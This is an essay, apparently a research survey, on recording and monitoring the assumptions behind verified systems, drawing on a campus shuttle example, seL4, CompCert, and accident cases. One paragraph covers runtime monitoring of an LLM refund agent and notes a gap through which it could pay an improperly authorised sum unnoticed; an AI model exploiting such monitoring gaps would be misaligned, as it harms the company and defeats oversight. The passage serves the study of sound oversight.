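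The method is fast enough to use while a design is still changing. Rouquette and colleagues checked 20,000 combinations of spacecraft capabilities and mission requirements in just over three minutes and found 401 that worked. They could only use linear inequalities. In their second study, of an aircraft's fuel system, heat depends on fuel flow multiplied by temperature, so they had to fix the flow. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) extends the same algebra to a class of statements about how events follow one another over time.

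### Contracts for learned components

Contracts are attractive for systems that contain neural networks because building and verifying one faithful model of the whole system is generally intractable, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues. But a network that recognises pedestrians comes without a specification. Pacti can derive one by working backwards from the contracts for the whole car and its controller. In one example from Incer and colleagues, the detector must recognise a pedestrian at distance *d* with a probability of at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never less than 0.6. At a distance of 1, the required probability is about 96%.

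Engineers can compare that figure with the detector's results on a test set. The comparison is useful only if the test images resemble what the car will encounter, and this assumption appears in neither contract. The controller's contract also comes from a model that treats each detection as independent of the others. But a detector that misses someone in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

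A *perception contract* states the conditions more explicitly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a set of possible outputs for each true state of the system, and the network's actual output must be in that set. This requirement applies only within a stated part of the environment, such as certain weather or lighting, so the contract can include assumptions like the visibility limit.

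Researchers seldom write such assumptions down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about systems that combine software with physical parts. Of the labels it gave them by subject, 54% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about neural networks were rare even for systems that used such networks. The paper also objects that contract methods treat assumptions as statements to prove formally, although assumptions connect a proof to an informal world. The objection is fair for discharged assumptions, but someone can still check those that remain at the top level against the world.

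*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions in a simulated car that must brake before it hits the one in front. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both within their error bound, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so all the testing can go to the other 65%. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could show that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees.

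The tool prints the whole argument as a tree whose branches end in proofs, tests and assumptions. One assumption is that full braking slows the car by a given amount at least 99% of the time. This assumption covers road friction, so an auditor who sees it can ask which roads the figure comes from. The figure in the case study wasn't measured on any road; Vin and colleagues assume that outside tests could supply it. They also leave the difference between the simulator and real roads to future work. In a second case study, on a drone, Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes, whereas the hand-written proofs for the car had taken significant time. As proofs become this quick to write, more of the remaining work will be gathering evidence for the assumptions.

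Researchers so far have less experience with passing assumptions from one learned component to another. *CUBICS* (2026) gives each component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as a type of weather, and estimates how likely that situation is. In principle, one component's guarantee could serve as evidence for the next one's assumption, but the evaluation covers only single components.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to language-model agents. In its example, an agent that handles refunds assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees to stay within the authorised amount. A monitor follows the agent's calls to other software and records failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, so a reviewer can tell whether the service or the agent was at fault. If the service authorises a $5,000 refund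 when company policy allows only $50, and the recorded calls don't reveal the mistake, the agent can pay the full amount without breaking its contract.

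## What goes into an assumption register, and what keeps it current?

An *assumption register* is a maintained list of assumptions, each with its evidence, its owner and the claims that depend on it. The owner is the person who should notice when the assumption stops being true. Contracts carry every undischarged assumption up to the top level of a design, where an auditor can see it, but they have no place for its evidence or owner, so engineers can keep both in the register.

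### One entry in full

An imaginary driverless shuttle carries passengers round a university campus at up to 8 metres per second. One requirement is that it must be at rest whenever it touches a pedestrian. Nobody can guarantee this if pedestrians may move arbitrarily fast, so the engineers assume a top pedestrian speed, *V*.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a property of this kind for any value of *V*. In their model, a robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

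*v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking rate, *A* its highest acceleration and *ε* the longest time between two control decisions. If *b* is 4, *A* is 1, *ε* is 0.1 and *V* is 3, a shuttle travelling at 8 metres per second needs 15.4 metres. It can take 2.1 seconds to stop, so raising *V* by 1 metre per second adds 2.1 metres to the distance.

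The register entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Wording | No pedestrian on the campus loop moves faster than 3 m/s. |
| Formal clause | speed of obstacle ≤ *V*, with *V* = 3 |
| Depends on it | the minimum-distance formula; the requirement to be at rest on contact |
| Evidence | video of 4,000 pedestrians on the loop, noon to 2 p.m., July; fastest 2.8 m/s |
| Range of validity | the campus loop, 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., all year except sports days |
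| Owner | the campus transport manager, by name |
| Effect if false | the shuttle may hit a person running at 6 m/s while still moving at 3.3 m/s |
| Monitor | the shuttle logs any pedestrian above 2.5 m/s and brakes for any above 3 m/s |
| Review | every 1 September, and after any change of route, sensors or operator |

An auditor can find gaps in the evidence by comparing the fields. Here the evidence comes from lunchtimes in July, but the range of validity includes term-time mornings, when students run to nine o'clock lectures. Anyone who has worked on the campus could raise that objection without understanding the proof. The evidence must also cover the fastest pedestrians. Traffic engineers often time crossing signals for a walking speed of about 1.2 metres per second, but that figure allows for slow walkers and would be far too low here.

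The entry should link to the formula, because people make mistakes when they copy numbers from it. With both speeds, the acceleration and the braking rate set to 1 and *ε* set to 0.05, the formula gives 1.70 metres. A table of distances for moving obstacles in the paper by Mitsch and colleagues lists 0.61 metres, which is the distance for stationary obstacles. This error doesn't affect the theorem, but a robot that used the table's figure would brake much too late.

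The "effect if false" field should show the owner whether a false assumption would injure someone or only invalidate the proof. Engineers sometimes add an assumption only to make a proof easier, as Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) points out, and the system may work perfectly well without it.

Stricter requirements need more entries in the register. If the shuttle must also leave approaching cyclists enough room to stop, the proof has to assume a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time for cyclists, each with its own evidence.

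The engineering association IEEE publishes a standard for cars, IEEE 2846, with a minimum set of assumptions about other road users, and a 2024 companion on how to apply them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits on how road users move. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of IEEE slides, illustrates this with the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road without warning. Choosing a limit on this basis partly means deciding which behaviour to ignore. Many adults can sprint at twice the shuttle's limit for pedestrian speed, so the register entry should record who decided to leave sprinters out and why.

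### When a component changes hands

Suppose the shuttle's maker buys its emergency-braking unit from a supplier who has never seen the campus. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, such a unit is a *safety element out of context*. The supplier has to guess how customers will use it, and delivers a list of these *assumptions of use* with the unit. The vehicle maker must check each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, someone has to change the vehicle or the unit.

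Railway suppliers use *safety-related application conditions*. Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, define these as demands that must be observed when using a safety-related system. Bitsch and Gough (2012), in *Safety-related Application Conditions*, write that they matter more as railways combine signalling equipment from several suppliers. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the supplier's indicative statement becomes an optative one for the customer. For example, "No pedestrian moves faster than 3 m/s" becomes "Operate the shuttle only where no pedestrian moves faster than 3 m/s".

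Unlike a bare assumption, that wording gives someone a duty to act, but it works only if the customer can comply. The university can suspend the shuttle on sports days, but it can't stop a student from running. Suppliers also have an incentive to write too many conditions, since each one moves work, and perhaps blame, to the customer. Both papers present the conditions as a compromise between safety and the burden on users. The second edition of the railway signalling standard IEC 62425 has a separate clause on managing them.

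In *Goal Structuring Notation*, the usual notation for drawing assurance cases, an assumption is an oval marked "A" beside the claim that relies on it. By convention, the diagram includes no support for the assumption itself. It shows which claims would lose their support if the assumption were false, but the oval has no space for an owner or a review date, so a project using the notation still needs a register.

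If the university sells the shuttle to a seaside town where joggers use the promenade, *V* may be wrong from the start. The sale doesn't make any trace link suspect, so the sale itself has to trigger a review. The university should hand over the register, and the town should name a new owner for each entry, who checks it against conditions on the promenade before the shuttle carries passengers. The maker still has to tell the town if new evidence contradicts an entry.

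### Choosing which assumptions to watch

A real system has far too many assumptions for anyone to watch them all closely. RAND, an American research organisation, met the same problem when it helped the US Army with long-term plans, and developed *assumption-based planning*. In this method, which Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains with the example of a dinner date, an assumption is *load-bearing* if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and *vulnerable* if events could plausibly overturn it. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both, and prepare three things for each:

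- A *signpost* is a warning sign that the assumption is failing. For the shuttle, it might be a rise in the number of pedestrians above 2.5 metres per second.
- A *shaping action* helps to keep the assumption true, such as fencing off the path from the sports hall.
- A *hedging action* prepares for its failure. If the shuttle slows to 5 metres per second near the sports hall but keeps the 15.4-metre rule, it can stop in time even for someone running at 6 metres per second, which needs only 12 metres.

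Dewar also recommends showing the list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because people then like to add any assumption that seems obvious to them.

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts the method to safety engineering. A *leading indicator* is a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Each indicator needs a link to its assumption, a way and a time to check it, and an action to take if the assumption has failed. Managers should agree on the action beforehand, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. For the same reason, Leveson suggests that people outside the project may need to do the checking.

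Leveson's examples come from TCAS, a device that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. One requirement is that it work with up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. The recorded assumption is that traffic may reach this density by 1990 and will not exceed it for the next 20 years. So someone needed to review the entry by 2010, even if nobody had noticed traffic increase. Links from the assumption lead to the calculations that engineers would have to redo.

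Leveson counts an assumption as vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. By that standard, the assumption that students don't sprint belongs in the register, even if the model can leave out sprinters as not reasonably foreseeable.

### Turning an entry into a check

Software can check some assumptions while the system runs. In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed *requirements monitoring*, in which a program checks for violations of the assumptions behind a system's requirements. For the shuttle's entry, the program would compare each pedestrian's measured speed with *V*.

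An engineer who writes such checks by hand may choose the wrong ones. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore derives them from the verified model, with a proof that the safety result applies to the current run if the checks pass. In its running example, a water tank that must not overflow, ModelPlex checks whether the model allows the change from one measurement to the next, because checking for an overflow would detect the problem too late.

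Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres, and the controller lets in 0.2 litres over the next second. The model predicts 9.2 litres, but the sensor reads 9.6. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the proof no longer covers what is happening, perhaps because a valve didn't close properly. The system can switch to a safe fallback while there is still room in the tank. In practice, the check allows for small disturbances.

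This check is called the *model monitor*, and ModelPlex derives two more. The *controller monitor* compares each command with those the verified model allows, and replaces a forbidden command before it reaches the valve. The *prediction monitor* tests whether a disturbance of limited size could make the tank unsafe before the next decision. The size must be limited because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model without limit. This limit is a new assumption about the world, so it needs its own entry in the register.

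The model monitor checks effects, so it can reveal a false assumption that nobody wrote down. On a wet road, the shuttle would slow less than the model predicts, and the monitor would report the mismatch even if no engineer had thought of rain. It would still miss anything the model has no variable for, such as the crates on the warehouse cart.

Detection may also come too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes a wrong command, which a monitor can discard before it has any effect, from a deviation that can be detected only from its physical effects. If the shuttle first measures the speed of a runner, 6 metres per second, when the runner is 15.4 metres away and brakes at once, it is still moving at about 2.5 metres per second when they meet. To stop in time, it must start braking when the runner is at least 20 metres away. The monitor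 in the register entry therefore relies on sensors that can measure a pedestrian's speed at that distance.

### Assumptions that no monitor can check

A camera can't measure the speed of a person hidden behind a parked van. If it fails to detect someone in plain view, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss them too. Checking an assumption about a sensor therefore requires a second, independent source of information.

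Some assumptions fail only at the moment of danger. TCAS assumes that the other aircraft won't make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats its escape instructions, and a monitor could report such a manoeuvre only once it had begun. Similarly, normal operation doesn't show whether a backup part would work if the main part failed, so engineers have to test that separately.

Operating experience can also refute a claim about a very rare event much more easily than it can support one. Leveson reports that Boeing expected its 787 batteries to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but they failed twice in the first 52,000. Those failures were strong evidence against the estimate, whereas 52,000 hours without a failure would barely have supported it, because a battery 100 times less reliable would probably also have run that long without failing.

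For all of these, the monitor field should name a test, an inspection or an audit with a date, instead of a program.

### How registers fare in practice

Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and in several of them information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. According to Leveson, the design assumed that the main and backup seals were independent, but engineers had shown years earlier that they were not. Nobody entered this finding in the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

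Collecting more data doesn't necessarily make accidents easier to predict. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 safety metrics a month, and none of them helped to predict the accident. Leveson therefore wants every indicator to trace to an assumption. A later analysis of the programme's safety management took this approach and identified 250 risks, most of which didn't need continual checking.

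People can also adjust a check so that it no longer detects a broken assumption. The design of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, relied on refrigeration to keep a toxic chemical cool. Before the gas leak of 1984, staff had turned the refrigeration off, most likely to save money, and the alarm threshold had been raised to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. The campus equivalent would be to raise the shuttle's alarm from 3 to 4 metres per second because it sounds too often, while leaving *V* at 3 in the distance formula. A trace link between the alarm and the formula would at least mark the formula as suspect.

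Dewar also describes organisations whose plans work so well that the original assumptions become routine and nobody thinks to challenge them. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar writes that a typical exercise finds one or two important unstated assumptions, but admits that the surprises these exercises prevent are hard to count.

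The closest thing to a trial took place at a drinking-water plant, where Leveson reports that researchers used a structured hazard analysis to look for warning signs. They found 43. The staff already used only six of these, and the plant adopted 14. This is good evidence that an informal list omits things its own users consider important, but it doesn't show that the longer list prevents accidents.

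Boilerplate entries, such as the earlier example "All hazards have been identified", are harder to measure. An auditor can identify them by asking each entry's owner what observation would make them change the wording.

### Safety cases that update with the software

AI developers may release a new version every week, which is too often for people to rewrite a safety case (an assurance case about safety) by hand. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes storing each claim in a form that the release software can read. Each record names and describes the property, and gives the measurement method, the result, the evidence and the context in which the claim is valid. In one example, the claim is that an image classifier keeps 85% accuracy under a particular attack. The evidence includes a code computed from the model's file, so the record can't be applied to a different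 model unnoticed. If the records don't satisfy the project's safety policy, the software blocks the release.

This would solve part of the shuttle's problem, because new pedestrian-tracking software could not go into service based on old test results. But a new running club on campus would not trigger anything, because it changes no file. The context in Zhao's example lists the type of model, the dataset and a software version, and a record has no field for an owner or a review date.

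The rules for combining records also need checking. If two models vote together and score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative choice. But the models may fail on different inputs, so both could be right on as few as 40% of them, and the pair's true score would be 0.4 if a disagreement counts as a failure. The rule is conservative only under an assumption about how the models' failures overlap, and the register should record that assumption too.

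## What do the assumption lists of seL4 and CompCert contain and leave out?

Researchers have published detailed lists of what the proofs assume for two well-known pieces of verified software, seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls the processor and keeps other programs apart. CompCert is a compiler that translates the programming language C into assembly language, a readable form of a processor's instructions. Most items on the two lists belong to the *trusted computing base*, the parts of a system and its tools that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system. The lists are not full assumption registers, because their items have no owners or review dates, but testers and attackers have had more than a decade to find out which items are false.

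### What the theorems state

seL4's main theorem is *functional correctness*: the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its formal specification describes. According to the seL4 project's overview of its proofs, some configurations have further theorems. One is that the machine code does what the C code does. Others are that the kernel prevents a program from changing data without permission (integrity), from blocking other programs' access to resources (availability) and from learning their secrets (confidentiality).

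The theorems that hold for seL4 depend on the processor and the build options, so an auditor first has to find out which version is running. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system of eight components built on seL4. The paper's list of trust assumptions discloses that the deployed kernel is not the fully verified configuration. A reader who saw only "built on seL4" would probably have assumed that the kernel was fully verified.

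CompCert's theorem is *semantic preservation*. If the compiler translates a program without reporting an error, the compiled code behaves in a way that the source program allows, provided the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined. "Behaviour" here means inputs, outputs and how the program ends, not running time or memory use. A proof that a C program never sends a motor more than 10 volts therefore also holds for the compiled code, but a proof that the program responds within 10 milliseconds may not.

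The theorem also covers only the middle of the compiler, which has 15 passes. CompCert's manual estimates that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs. The other 10% include some early simplifications of the source text and the final assembling and linking.

### The seL4 list, item by item

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Some are also clauses in the formal proof, while others exist only as English sentences:

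| Item | Assumption | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | about 340 lines on ARM processors are correct | formal for the routines that the C code calls |
| Hardware | it works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it | prose |
| Cache and address-translation management | the assembly routines do this correctly, and it doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour | formal |
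| Boot code | about 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a valid starting state | formal |
| Virtual memory | the developers found every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs | conditions proved, completeness only in prose |
| Direct memory access | no device other than the processor and its memory unit interferes with memory | prose |
| Side channels (confidentiality only) | the hardware model includes every path by which information can flow | prose, and known to be false |

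The prover helps keep the formal items complete. Anna, in *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the seL4 forum, explains that a person lists the kernel's entry points once by hand. The prover then requires either a proof or an explicit assumption for every function the kernel can call from those points, and the proof fails if a function has neither. Most of these assumptions are in two files, one for the machine and one for the boot code, so an auditor can read the exact clauses.

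The virtual memory item has no such protection. Virtual memory translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations. The kernel uses it to keep programs apart, and the developers proved that it does. But the kernel's own reads and writes go through the same translation, so an error could change which memory the kernel uses. The developers worked out the conditions the kernel must meet to prevent this and proved that it meets them. They admit that they may have missed a condition: "Our machine-checked proof doesn't force us to be complete at this point."

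Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious card could overwrite the kernel. The developers conclude that anyone who uses such a device must also verify its driver. This assumption therefore gives the customer a duty, much like the railway suppliers' application conditions.

A *side channel* is an unintended path for information, such as the time that a memory access takes. The developers list the assumption that the model includes all of these paths, but write, "We know this not to be the case." They list it so that readers know the limits of the confidentiality theorem, which covers storage inside the kernel but not timing.

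The developers also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that the proof checker worked correctly. They list these two assumptions separately and consider them much less likely to fail than the other seven.

Moving an item from the list into the model reduces what an auditor must trust, but it can create new assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written with AI agents, about xv6, a small operating-system kernel. Its processor model includes the *translation lookaside buffer*, which stores recent address translations and which seL4's proof leaves out. The model gives the buffer exactly 64 entries and a fixed place for each address, although real chips can differ. The team also found and fixed a bug in the model.

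A command in the proof assistant prints every axiom the xv6 theorem uses, so nobody has to maintain that part of the list by hand. But a hardware model consists mostly of definitions, which the command doesn't print. The team therefore had to list its models of the disk, the memory and power failures separately, and test them against real behaviour.

### The trusted parts of CompCert

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the official releases and two research versions. They looked at each place where an error could lead to wrong code despite the proof:

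| Part | What could go wrong | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker (Coq, now Rocq) | it accepts a false theorem | about one critical bug a year in Coq, but no known effect on CompCert |
| Extraction | the translation of the verified compiler into a runnable OCaml program changes its meaning | no known wrong code |
| External algorithms | unverified OCaml code behaves differently from its description in Coq | no known faults |
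| Front end and C semantics | the compiler misreads the program, or the formal meaning of C differs from the standard | a few rare cases |
| Back end and assembly semantics | the compiler prints the wrong instruction, or the model misdescribes the processor | most of the faults |

One of the external algorithms decides which values to keep in the processor's registers. CompCert treats the results of these algorithms as suggestions that it can check. But Coq also treats each algorithm as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé show how this can be false, using a function that counts its own calls. Coq proves that two calls return equal values, but the running program returns 1 and then 2. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that CompCert's algorithms could cause a wrong result this way.

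One error in CompCert's front end involved two arrays named *t*, an outer one with three elements and an inner one with four. The C standard required a new variable to take its size from the inner array, but CompCert used the outer one and made the variable a byte too short. The theorem still held, because it covers the program only as the front end has interpreted it.

After the last verified pass, unverified code expands some compound instructions and prints the result as text. The code for copying a block of memory incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, so CompCert could produce a wrong program without warning on four processor families. In one of the research versions, the compiler printed "and" instead of "nand", which inverts every bit of the result.

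CompCert's formal model lists the registers that compound instructions overwrite when they use them as scratch space. These lists are assumptions, and on several processors they were incomplete. The omissions apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert didn't keep anything important in the missing registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that relied on one of those registers, the compiler would have produced wrong code even though every proof succeeded. A reviewer could find the omissions by comparing the lists with the code that expands the instructions, though testing the existing compiler couldn't reveal them.

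CompCert's model also assumes that a request for memory never fails. In theory, a verified optimisation could delete a programmer's check for running out of memory, because the check is unnecessary under that assumption. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that does this.

In 2013, seL4's list of assumptions included the compiler. To remove it, seL4 uses a separate tool that compares the compiled kernel with the C code as interpreted in seL4's proofs. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, argued against using CompCert for this because nobody could be certain that the two projects give C the same formal meaning. The two suppliers in the car example had the same problem with the word "error".

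Monniaux and Boulmé also point out that academics have worked hard to eliminate extraction and the axioms that connect Coq to outside code, although nobody had found a CompCert fault in either. Meanwhile, the code that prints instructions lacked systematic tests. The list alone would not have corrected these priorities, because it doesn't show how likely each item is to fail.

### Testing CompCert with random programs

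Some of the evidence comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one whose output differs from the majority. This method requires programs with only one correct output, so Csmith's programs avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and don't depend on 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler.

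In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used. CompCert had far fewer, in different places:

- Six bugs in the unverified front end silently produced wrong code. One program asked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The compiled program answered no, because CompCert had chosen the wrong kind of comparison.
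- Two bugs involved the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with the offset −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The model had no limit on this number because the developers expected the assembler to reject values that were too large, and it did.
- A handful of other bugs made the compiler crash.

The team found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although every other compiler it tested had bugs in the corresponding part. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case where CompCert's development version generated wrong code. CompCert's main developer had responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to cover the conversions that caused them.

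A reply to Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, describes later cases in which Csmith made CompCert's back end stop with an internal error. These don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces code. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or dynamic memory allocation, so its results are little evidence of how CompCert handles them.

### How much work the lists save

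The main argument for such lists is that reviewers can use them to decide where to look. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, wrote in 2009 that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation" and leaves the assumptions as the place to attack. The verified code has since grown to about 10,000 lines. On ARM, about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code remain for reviewers to check.

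The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including boot code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware or compiler. CompCert's faults were also in the parts that its proof doesn't cover. A reviewer with limited time would have done better to study the unverified parts than to reread the verified code.

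However, the number of items is a poor measure of the remaining work. "The PowerPC model is correct" is one item, but it depends on thousands of details, including the width of that 16-bit field. A reviewer can tell from the list that the model needs checking, but not that the limit is missing.

### Lists as fine print

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, compare assumption lists to the small print of an insurance policy, which people discover only after a disaster. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The seL4 project's own page explaining why the proofs do not guarantee this was the second search result for "seL4 proofs".

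Experts also find the theorems hard to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. That work did not include checking whether any of the assumptions were true of a real machine. Murray and van Oorschot add that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to do such checks.

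It is also hard to know which guarantees still hold when one assumption fails. The confidentiality theorem requires all interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) to be off, except the timer's. A company might need interrupts from its network card and want only to keep programs out of one another's memory. The kernel may well do this, but the theorem doesn't cover a system with those interrupts on, and when Murray and van Oorschot wrote, nobody had proved a version that did. Adding a field to an assumption register for the effect of each failure would help only if someone worked out what those effects are.

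Murray and van Oorschot divide assumptions into three categories, which call for different checks:

| Category | Example from seL4 | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assumptions, which the system's builders can control | only the timer interrupt is on | inspect the configuration |
| Attack-model expectations, about what an attacker can do | attackers learn nothing from timing | compare them with known attacks |
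| Domain hypotheses, about things that nobody on the project controls | the hardware meets its specification | look for evidence about the chip |

They keep the attacker's abilities separate because researchers may be tempted to complete a proof by assuming a weaker attacker. The assumption that unverified assembly code is correct doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories, since the project could remove it by verifying the code.

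### The load-exclusive monitor

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved the confidentiality theorem in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*. It concerns *partitions*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor. The theorem covers any two possible runs of the machine that start out identical in one partition, in the scheduler and in any partition that may send information to the first. After any number of steps, the first partition's contents will still be the same in both runs, so a secret elsewhere in the machine can't affect them.

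The proof took 21 months and revealed several leaks in the kernel's design. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last access token for it disappears, so one partition could learn whether another still had a token. The team therefore assumed that the system starts with a spare copy of each such token where no partition can reach it. They then had to prove that this assumption was enough to close the leak. Such an assumption deserves more trust than one added just to finish a proof.

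The team also described a leak that the proof could miss. If someone adapted seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, they might forget to clear those registers when switching partitions. The next partition could then read data left there by the previous one, and the proof might still hold. The team classed this under the assumption that the hardware matches the model, and wrote that preventing it would require checking the model against the actual processor.

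Within a month after they wrote this, Anna Lyons discovered such a leak on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified seL4, rather than on a new processor. It involved the *load-exclusive monitor*, a small piece of processor state that helps programs share data safely. The LDREX instruction reads a memory location and sets the monitor. The STREX instruction writes to memory only if the monitor is still set, and reports whether it succeeded.

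The kernel didn't clear the monitor when it switched partitions. One partition could therefore send a bit to the next by choosing whether to run LDREX just before its turn ended. The next partition could read the bit by trying STREX and checking whether it succeeded. The hardware model had no variable for the monitor because the kernel never used it.

This was a wrong assumption rather than a missing one. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had written that programs can directly access only the information sources in the model, which are the machine's registers and readable memory. An auditor could have tested that claim by using the processor manual to list everything that one program can change and another can observe. But the paper's example was about future processors, so it gave readers little reason to doubt the current one. Murray and van Oorschot don't connect Lyons's discovery with the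 written warning, so the case is weak evidence that such warnings help people find faults.

Within months, Lyons's discovery led researchers to begin a more systematic search, using a more detailed ARM model to determine by proof whether the kernel needed to clear any other state. The model's authors had tested it against real processors, but it also has gaps. On RISC-V, a different family of processors, two of the printed axioms in the xv6 project's list describe the monitor's counterpart.

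### Row-hammer and Spectre

Attackers have since shown that assumptions about ordinary, working hardware can also be false. In a *row-hammer* attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. Murray and van Oorschot point out that formal models implicitly assume that only a write to a cell can change it. seL4's general hardware item covers this assumption, but no item mentions memory cells, so an auditor had no specific claim to question. The project's page warns that a cosmic ray could change memory at random, but row-hammer is more serious for security because an attacker can cause the change deliberately.

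*Spectre*, which became public in January 2018, exploits processors' guesses about what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading it. The processor may read past the end of the list before the check finishes. It then discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in the *cache*, a fast store for recently used data, which an attacker may be able to detect by timing memory accesses. Before 2018, someone could have used a processor model without this guessing to prove that the code affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables use. The proof would still be valid for that model, but the claim is false for many real processors. Murray and van Oorschot warn that adding this behaviour to the model gives no protection against the next unexpected feature.

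Spectre did not contradict seL4's confidentiality theorem, because Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had excluded timing and named shared caches as a known leak. But Spectre made the exclusion matter more. A customer who had accepted it as a minor risk in 2013 had good reason to reconsider, but could not have learned this from the wording of the list. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* now names Spectre and the related attack Meltdown beside its hardware assumption.

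Researchers are trying to reduce what the list excludes. *Time Protection* (2018) describes a defence for seL4 that removes timing leaks as far as the hardware allows. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches. When it switches between partitions, it clears the smaller caches and waits until a fixed time, so the length of the switch leaks no information.

*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work to bring this defence into the proof. One problem is keeping communication one-way. If a sender and a receiver share a page of memory, the receiver's reads can push data out of the cache, which slows the sender's next access and reveals to the sender that the receiver has used the page. Preventing this without wasting cache space or copying all the data requires hardware that can clear selected parts of the cache.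 Once the proof covers timing, the list will need new assumptions about how the caches work.

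## When systems failed on a false assumption, had anyone written it down?

A false assumption can be in any of four states before it does harm. It may have gone unnoticed. The project's engineers may have agreed on it somewhere outside reviewers wouldn't see. It may have been stated openly but wrong, like the seL4 team's published claim about which information sources a program can read. Or it may have been true when it was recorded and become false when the system or its surroundings changed. These states can overlap, and one accident can involve several assumptions.

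The difference matters because a trace link does little for an assumption that nobody has put into words. Four cases have unusually good evidence about what people had recorded:

| System | What went wrong | How its developers had checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket | lost on its first flight, 1996 | qualified by tests and reviews |
| Boeing 737 MAX | two crashes, 2018 and 2019 | certified by the aviation regulator |
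| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 faults, published in 2017 | formally verified |
| lean-zip | two faults, found in 2026 | formally verified in part |

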